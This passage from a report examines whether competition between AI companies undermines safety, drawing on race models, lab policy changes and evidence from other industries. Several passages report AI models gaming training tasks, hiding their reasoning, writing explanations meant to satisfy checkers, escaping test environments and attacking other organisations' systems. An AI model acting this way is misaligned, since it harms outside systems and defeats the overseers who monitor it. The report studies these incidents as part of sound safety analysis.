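The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

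The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe next. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the main analysis, and the simpler versions didn't show it.

The experiment also can't show whether being first pays in practice, because its designers chose the size of the prize. They set it at about eleven times what two safe players would each earn from the rounds of an average race. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same people would have taken risks without one.

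### What would decide between the models

In these models, companies rush only if speed is rewarded. Without that reward, the companies in Gan's scenario would do very little capability research, and those in Choi and colleagues' model would not rush if their tests were perfect. Two companies in these models may also fail to slow down even when both would prefer to.

The two papers disagree about whether companies can escape the rush by themselves. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that it can, even without government involvement. The results differ mainly because companies in Gan's model choose their speed once, so none can punish a rival that breaks its promise, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react at any time. Real companies can react, but they may not find out about a broken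 promise soon enough.

The models also disagree about whether danger can stop a race. In Choi and colleagues' model and in both of Fudenberg and Koh's, companies stop racing once the danger to themselves is great enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe doesn't change what companies do, because each company suffers it regardless of its own actions. Which result applies depends on whether a company thinks its own restraint would make a disaster less likely or expects a rival to cause one anyway.

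Several measurements would help to show which model fits AI best:

| What to measure | Points towards a rush | Points towards waiting or restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers a company keeps once a rival matches its model | much more than half | about half |
| What an accident would cost the company itself | little compared with its profits | much more than its profits |
| Whether different companies' models have the same faults | yes, if tests are good | yes, if tests are poor |
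| How long a company can hide a more capable model | many months | a few weeks |
| What rivals do when one company delays | they keep their pace | they delay too |

The first is probably the easiest to measure. Platforms that sell access to many companies' models could see how much business a company loses when a rival catches up, and whether it keeps more after a two-month lead than after a two-week one. Customers on these platforms may behave differently from a bank that has built one company's model into its software, so the answer could vary across the market. A developer might have to hurry to win programmers, who can switch in an afternoon, but lose little by making banks wait another month.

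## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers promise stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a company can rewrite its framework when keeping a promise becomes burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten theirs to take account of their rivals' actions.

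### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

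The condition about overall risk is easy to meet when a criminal can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, because a second unguarded model adds little risk. A company could then drop most of a safeguard and truthfully report that the overall risk had hardly changed. In Varian's weakest-effort case, careful companies cut back to the level of the least careful one for the same reason. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals limits such cuts, but only slightly if the rivals' safeguards are very weak.

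Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI clearly included it because of competition, since it applies only if a rival acts first. But the clause only permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard, and the company would have to announce the change. The same framework also includes a promise that later proved burdensome. It requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for models at the most dangerous level of capability, which OpenAI calls Critical.

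Anthropic's change went further. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

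Jared Kaplan said it made no sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," in remarks quoted by Firstpost. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be tying itself to the mast, Semafor reports. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who chose to be tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. A company in a close race might want to bind itself for the same reason.

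When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. It said that tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that politicians had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

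A company without rivals would face the same unclear tests and unattainable security standard, but it could pause without being overtaken. Anthropic expected to fall short of its old requirements because of these technical problems, and competition was much of the reason it would no longer accept the pause those requirements called for.

The new policy includes promises that depend on competitors:

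| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | yes, until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | a significant effort to match it | not necessarily |

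The list does not cover a close race in which one rival is careless. That is the most dangerous case in many of the models of AI races, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by promising to delay. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic kept other promises that apply whatever its rivals do. It promises to maintain its protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic has had the weapons protections in place since May 2025 and describes their cost as reasonable. The promises that survived are therefore mostly ones it could keep even if its rivals did not do the same. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April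 and July.

The weapons protections are also evidence against the table of issues, which predicted low investment in them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic believes its own policy encouraged some of these safeguards. Its filters turned out to be affordable, and a company might also fear the consequences if an attack were traced to its chatbot. The prediction is more accurate for the more expensive defences against skilled teams, where Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry.

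### Less time to test and document

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days for safety work that had once taken months, and linked the change to pressure to keep up with rivals. The Decoder noted the same month that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews greatly since GPT-4.

OpenAI's explanation is that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep pace. It has built automated tests for this and still has experts do slower "deep dives". A few days of automated testing might cover more than a month of manual testing would, so the shorter reviews don't prove that testing got worse. But competition encourages faster releases, so it is a likely cause of the shorter reviews, even if OpenAI used the remaining time well.

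Companies have also released some models without publishing safety documents at the same time. Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" that describes how they tested a new model and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. None of the companies blamed competition. Writing a card takes little effort compared with training a model, so carelessness is as plausible an explanation as haste. A company that published its card late may also have run its tests on time. While a card was missing, though, customers had less information for comparing the models' safety.

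In August 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed account of how its work had moved faster than its checks. The company trains its models on simulated tasks, and by that spring it was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating. Because of several misconfigurations, a fraction of training runs had also trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

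In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use and restored them only after fixing them. To study the effects of such flaws, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that previous models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems.

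Anthropic attributes the mistakes to the volume of new tasks and messy code, and doesn't mention rivals. A monopolist could make the same mistakes, though it would have less reason to increase production so quickly. The month-long freeze is evidence against the claim that competition undermines investment in safety, because the company accepted a delay in a close race. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat on customers' tasks.

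### A customer with another supplier

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement could allow a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens.

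Anthropic didn't weaken its safeguards in this case, and it lost the contract as a result. Competition mattered because the customer could use another supplier. Customers should be able to leave a supplier that is merely difficult, but one company's refusal may protect nobody if another will accept the work. The supply chain label was an additional, political penalty, and a government might have put even more pressure on a company that was its only supplier.

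### Models that companies held back

If rivalry always beat caution, companies would release every model that customers would pay for. They have kept several back, for different reasons:

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | decided in April 2026 against a public release, then gave selected organisations access | cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's Astra | slowed its release, then limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first | possible Critical capability |
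| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | held it back | more time to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | had no plans in August 2026 to release it | routine experiment |

Gizmodo reports the decision on Mythos, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports the limits on Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it also said its new safety requirements slow its releases.

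Not every unreleased model should be counted as a sacrifice, as Anthropic's Model 2 shows. Anthropic told Axios that it often trains versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff were using Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data. A company that keeps a model for itself gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow the race.

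On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause the same day.

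OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, changes that customers would hardly notice. It said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

OpenAI acted before it could have known whether Anthropic, its closest rival, would do the same. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic didn't disclose its own pause in riskier training until the end of August.

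This is the best evidence that a company in a close race can still slow down, but it has limits. Two weeks is short even compared with the four months or so by which open models trail closed ones, although the hold on the largest run may have been a bigger setback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Both companies also stopped only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. By then they were protecting their reputations as well as the public, and pausing looked responsible in August, though it would have looked like weakness in June.

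The journalist Beatrice Nolan thinks the two companies had begun to compete over who took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. If Nolan is right, rivalry improved safety for a few weeks, but only in ways that made good publicity.

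### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in mid-2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with dangerous requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude in most of its tests. Anthropic's decision to publish a result that favoured a competitor suggests that it wasn't thinking only about sales.

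The exercise required little sacrifice from either company, though. It covered models that customers were already using, so it couldn't delay a release, and neither company had to reveal how it trained its models. Relations were otherwise poor. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but offered to keep access open for safety tests. Rivals can evidently cooperate on safety when they give up little by doing so, but the exercise didn't show whether either would wait for the other's results before launching a new model.

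### Doubts inside the companies

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One worry was that models increasingly hide their reasoning or write explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. If so, reading models' reasoning may already be getting less useful, though the reports don't link this to a decision to save money or time.

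Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. In response, OpenAI pointed to its new requirements, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

The Axios report is stronger evidence that employees were alarmed than that companies had weakened their safety practices. When it appeared, the companies had not released the models in question, which is what a cautious company would do. The employees feared what their employers might do next, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

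Insiders also disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that one researcher told the public that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, agrees that the companies aren't careful enough but puts more weight on their culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi takes up Robinson's argument and says that determined people can get around any rule. If Robinson is right, reducing competition would help less than the race argument implies, because a bad culture would persist even if the companies agreed to stop racing. The two explanations can overlap, because years of hurrying may have produced the culture.

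### What outside reviewers could see

Outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their pauses, but companies rarely announce that they skipped a test. Former employees disclose some of what the companies leave out, and they tend to describe what went wrong. The public record therefore includes the companies' best decisions and the worst examples their critics can cite, but probably omits many ordinary decisions.

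In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

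This is worrying in a race because if a risk is low due to models' limited abilities, safeguards have to improve as fast as the models do to keep it low. The review doesn't show that rivalry made Anthropic's safeguards weak. Nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, so a company with unlimited time might have received some of the same criticism.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and part of its methodology in response to the company's comments. The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data. It could still remove confidential material, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and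 whether they affected the findings.

With that access, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic had said in February that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. When the evidence is that unclear, a company with rivals close behind has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed one. The reviewers didn't accuse Anthropic of this in either review, but reviewers with good access are the most likely to notice if a company does it.

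### Politics, share sales and scarce chips

A company may suspend a model because of government restrictions, which outsiders could mistake for voluntary restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models because of US government restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift its ban.

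Plans to sell shares can push companies towards either speed or caution. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations, but a public disaster shortly before a listing would also be expensive. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that OpenAI's pause came as investors were complaining about its growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some online commenters suspected that "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that was going badly. They had no evidence that this had happened at OpenAI, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

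A shortage of computing power could have similar effects. A company without enough chips to serve a large model to everyone has a reason to offer it only to a few selected organisations. It might also cut safety experiments to free up chips for customers, but a monopolist with the same shortage could do that too.

When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned Anthropic's record, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biology and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Calvin's list included the weakened pause promise, $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may protect the public in some decisions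 and race its competitors in others.

All of these companies have had close rivals in the past few years, so the nearest available comparison is with OpenAI's own past. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it had a clear lead. Its reviews reportedly became shorter as others caught up, as the race argument predicts. But over the same period OpenAI also automated its tests, released models more often and became a much larger business, and any of these changes could have shortened the reviews even without competition.

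## What other industries show

Other industries make it easier to compare organisations that have close rivals with ones that don't. Some hospitals have many competitors within half an hour's drive and others have none. Governments have also introduced or discouraged competition at known dates. Several industries have problems that resemble particular AI issues, though none is much like AI as a whole.

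### Shorter waits, more deaths

In 1991, the British government made hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) compete for contracts. Local health authorities and some family doctors bought the care. They negotiated prices with the hospitals and mainly wanted more patients treated sooner. They knew how long patients waited, but nobody published figures on the quality of each hospital's care.

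*Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) uses deaths from heart attacks to measure the quality of hospital care. It compares hospitals with many nearby rivals to those with few, from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it, so any effect of competition should have grown and shrunk with the policy.

Competition between hospitals shortened waiting times, but heart-attack patients were more likely to die in areas with more competition. In the working-paper version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) report that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outweighed the gains from better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare Europe (2008) puts at 7 percent.

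A hospital lost little business by neglecting heart attack patients, because they went wherever the ambulance took them, whereas someone waiting for a new hip could go elsewhere if the queue was too long. The study's main weakness is that it relies on patients who had no choice of hospital. Hospitals may have cut back on emergency care and improved the services that patients or their doctors could choose, and Propper and colleagues accept that overall quality could have risen.

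The closest match in AI is a property that buyers would value if they could see it, such as whether an agent admits that it hasn't finished a task. Benchmark scores correspond to waiting times.

### The same hospitals under new rules

England reintroduced competition between hospitals in the 2000s, but changed the rules:

| | 1990s | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | health authorities and some family doctors | patients, advised by their doctors |
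| Price of planned treatment | negotiated | fixed by the government |
| Information about quality | none published | some published |

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals before and after patients gained the right to choose where they were treated. They expected the change to matter most where several hospitals were close together, since patients with only one hospital nearby still had little choice. After the reform, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Spending did not measurably rise. The researchers valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year, using $100,000 per year of life, which implies roughly 4,800 years of life saved annually. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*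 (2011) also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas.

In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper gives two reasons for the opposite results. Hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less, and doctors had better information for steering patients away from low-quality hospitals. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Better management may also have helped, because other researchers found that English hospitals with more rivals were better run.

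Later studies only partly support the good news. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed individual patients for nine years, including 288,279 with heart attacks. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, looked at planned operations, which are the ones hospitals compete for. Their results differ from one treatment to the next:

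| Treatment | Measure of poor care | Typical rate | Effect of the reform where hospitals had rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | death within 30 days | 7% | no clear change |
| Stroke | death within 30 days | 17% | no clear change |
| Broken hip | death within 30 days | 3.5% | down 0.62 points |
| Planned hip replacement | emergency return to hospital | 5.7% | up 0.57 points |
| Planned knee replacement | emergency return to hospital | 1.9% | up 0.30 points |

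The improvement for broken hips only just reached statistical significance. For planned heart bypass operations, the reform had no effect.

Moscelli and colleagues think the planned hip and knee operations got worse because the fixed price didn't cover their cost. A hospital that loses money on each operation has no financial reason to attract more patients by doing it well. Similarly, an AI company that sells unlimited use of a chatbot for a flat fee may lose money on its heaviest users, and would then gain little by improving what those users care about most.

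The two periods together suggest that publishing a good measure can make competition more useful, at least for harms that fall on the buyer, such as cheating. But heart attacks are common and every hospital can count the resulting deaths in the same way, whereas nobody can rank AI companies by how many catastrophes they have caused.

### When customers want leniency

Fixed prices push firms to compete on whatever else their customers want. In hospitals that was mostly better care, but drivers who take an old car for an emissions test want it to pass. The driver chooses and pays the garage, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say.

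*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages and other testing facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Bennett and colleagues conclude that competition encourages illegal leniency, especially where firms can't compete freely on price. However, their evidence is a correlation, and districts with many garages may also have different cars or drivers.

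Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) treats Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. As competition increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and less correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded.

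Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that parts of the credit rating market penalise quality, because borrowers hire whichever agency requires the least of them for a top rating.

Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined this finding in 2015 and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. The emissions result also has limits. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if each firm responds to new competitors by finding its own niche, or if misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

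Chatbot flattery resembles the emissions test, since someone who asks a chatbot about his business plan may be hoping for approval. The filter against dangerous requests resembles it less closely. Every driver with a dirty car gains from a lenient test, but most AI customers never ask for anything dangerous. They want fewer mistaken refusals, which a company can provide by making its filter more accurate. Competition does damage if the company instead loosens the filter for everyone because that is cheaper.

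The credit rating agencies are a better comparison for the firms that test AI models. If developers pay for their own evaluations and can choose who does them, an evaluator that finds too many problems may lose business to a more lenient one. An overly generous credit rating is exposed when the borrower defaults, but an evaluator's failure to detect a dangerous ability may go unnoticed for years, or until it leads to a disaster.

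### Scientists in a hurry

Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional structure usually want to publish it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used this competition to measure how haste affects quality. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures, scores each one by standard measures such as its resolution. According to Clancy, who writes a newsletter about research on innovation, scientists also report when they collected their data, so Hill and Stein could see how many teams were working on the same protein.

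In a simple model, a scientist who spends longer working out a protein's structure gets a better result, but each extra week raises the risk that another team publishes first. The most promising proteins attract the most teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the structures that matter most.

The data fit this prediction. Structures with more scientific potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. Hill and Stein found a weaker pattern among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. This suggests that the lower quality isn't only because important proteins may be harder to work on, since that difficulty should have affected both groups equally. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of bringing the poor structures up to standard at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, a wide range that reflects the uncertainty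 of the estimate.

The scientists rushed because journals and colleagues gave most of the credit to whoever came first. Hidden quality can't explain this result, since the archive publishes the scores. In *Scooped!*, a companion study, Hill and Stein (2025) find that the loser of such a race was less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. Scientists guessed that the drop in citations would be 59 percent, according to iSchools, an association of university departments. People who overestimate the penalty for coming second will rush more than the real penalty justifies, and the same could be true of AI executives. If so, measuring how many customers a company loses by releasing late would not be enough to predict how companies behave.

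Testing before release is the AI issue most like this. In both cases the work takes time, its benefits are hard to turn into a reward, and a rival may finish first. But a protein race ends with one publication, while an AI company can keep improving a model after launch and can lose customers if it doesn't. Another team can also redo a poor protein structure later, whereas an insufficiently tested AI model may do permanent damage. Few other fields score every result as structural biology does, so researchers will struggle to check whether the finding holds elsewhere.

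### Fixing flaws that rivals share

Software companies often use the same code, so one security flaw can affect several companies' products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies released a fix, or patch, depending on how many others shared the flaw. This is a cleaner test than comparing a competitive market with a monopoly, because the companies all face the same kind of problem.

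Research on software patching found that competition pushes companies to patch faster. Customers have good reason to be annoyed if they are still exposed after their vendor's rival has fixed the same flaw. Companies in other markets also sped up patching, even though they weren't competing for the same customers, probably because publishing a patch shows attackers where to look and makes it riskier for everyone else to wait.

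A later study, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), found a different pattern in web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. In data on flaws discovered and patched from 2007 to 2016, companies patched faster when a few of them held most of the market, though the benefit was smaller if one company was too dominant. Both results can be right, because Arora and colleagues counted the companies that shared a particular flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated the whole market was. A large browser company has more users to lose than a small one, even if it has fewer rivals.

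Fast patching also doesn't mean the product was safe when it went on sale. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses a theoretical model to show why a company might release software with more bugs and repair it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers need it, so it makes sense to build up a large number of customers first. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then invests more in patching. Customers aren't necessarily worse off, because they can use the software sooner. In this model, a monopolist keeps customers waiting longer than is best for society.

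Competition of this kind should help most with AI flaws that several companies share and become public, such as a new way of hijacking an agent's instructions. Even these flaws are harder to fix than holes in ordinary software, which a programmer can often close completely. A developer who trains a model to resist one attack can't be sure that it will resist a slightly different one.

### Firms with less to lose

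Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. A company that expects large future profits has a strong reason not to risk its survival, and that reason weakens when rivals reduce the profits it can expect.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why serious trouble in American banking began only in the early 1980s. By then the government had insured deposits for about fifty years, charging banks the same rate however risky they were, which gave them a reason to gamble. Keeley argued that a bank's charter, its licence to operate, had been valuable while banks faced little competition, so they took care not to lose it. Once competition made charters less valuable, banks held less capital and took more risks with their loans.

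Suppose a bank can lend safely and earn $10 million this year. Or it can make risky loans, which have an 80 percent chance of earning $30 million and a 20 percent chance of ruining it, in which case the insurance repays its depositors. A bank that survives also keeps its future profits. These are its expected gains, in millions of dollars:

| | Future profits worth 100 | Future profits worth 50 |
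|---|---|---|
| Lend safely | 110 | 60 |
| Take the gamble | 104 | 64 |

The bank is careful when its future profits are worth more than $70 million and gambles when they are worth less. If competition cuts them from $100 million to $50 million, the bank starts to gamble, even though nobody there has become greedier and the gamble is the same.

Keeley's working paper tested the explanation on 85 large American bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, and found that falling charter values went with more risk. Many later studies, though not all, also found that banks with more valuable charters are safer. Most of these studies tested only the link between a bank's value and its caution, so they don't show how much of the lost value was due to competition. Banks also faced large swings in interest rates between 1970 and 1986.

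Evidence from airlines is closer to everyday safety spending. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Accidents are rare, so a few bad years can sway the results. Rose also measured profits rather than competition, and profits can fall for other reasons, such as expensive fuel or a recession.

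In a more recent study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. Managers who are just short of a target may be the most tempted to save on safety, because a small saving could be enough to reach it. If AI companies behave the same way, the risk would be greater in a quarter when revenue is slightly below what investors expect than in one when the company is doing badly.

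The bank example is most relevant to AI disasters that would cost more than a company is worth, because limited liability, like deposit insurance, leaves somebody else to pay for the worst outcomes. The airline example is more relevant to routine work, such as monitoring models and keeping services running, which a company short of money might cut. Unlike AI companies, airlines had to meet detailed safety rules even in bad years, so low profits could have a larger effect in AI.

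For the leading AI companies, current profits and expected future profits now suggest opposite conclusions about safety. OpenAI's operating losses would be a bad sign in an airline. But investors value the company highly because they expect large profits later, so by Keeley's reasoning it has a lot to lose and therefore a reason to be cautious. If cheap open models eliminated those expected profits, OpenAI would no longer have that reason.

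A high valuation is less reassuring for an AI company than for a bank, though. The bank in the example keeps its future profits as long as it survives. An AI company may also have to keep up with its rivals, so higher expected profits give it more to lose from falling behind as well as from a disaster.

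## Whether companies should cooperate on the issues that markets neglect

A government that dislikes the results of competition can change what companies compete on, as England did when it fixed hospital prices and published more about quality. It can also set a minimum standard that every company must meet, or let rivals agree to do more than any of them would alone. Companies and governments tried or proposed versions of all these remedies for AI in 2026. Agreements between rivals are the most awkward, because competition law exists largely to prevent them.

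### What rivals can share

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several ways AI companies could work together on safety. They could test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, share methods for aligning models, pool computing power for safety tests, and write common technical standards. They could also agree to pause development when a model turns out to be dangerous.

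Apart from the pause, these forms of cooperation mostly leave each company free to decide what it sells and when. If Google tells OpenAI how an agent got out of a test, both can still release their next models whenever they like.

Sharing research partly solves the spillover problem. If four companies each pay for one useful safety method and publish it, each gets four methods for the price of one. But a company that keeps its own method secret still gets the other three, so the exchange works best if the members can exclude companies that contribute nothing.

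Companies give up less by sharing incident reports, but the first to publish one gets bad publicity, as OpenAI did over the Hugging Face incident. An early warning about Anthropic's January incident might have helped OpenAI, but Anthropic couldn't have given one because it hadn't noticed the incident. Companies that promise to share incidents can therefore share only those their monitoring detects.

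Common tests would let customers and regulators compare models. They could also catch dangers that one company's testers tend to miss, though if every company relied on the same test, they would all miss the same dangers.

### Automatic illegality and the weighing of effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal *per se*, or automatically, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

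Antitrust law usually treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as automatically illegal. Three oil companies that promised each other to pump 10 percent less would probably break the law even if they wanted to protect the climate. An agreement between AI companies to pause development would have much the same form.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shows how much depends on the form an agreement takes. His two articles together suggest roughly this:

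| What the companies do | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|
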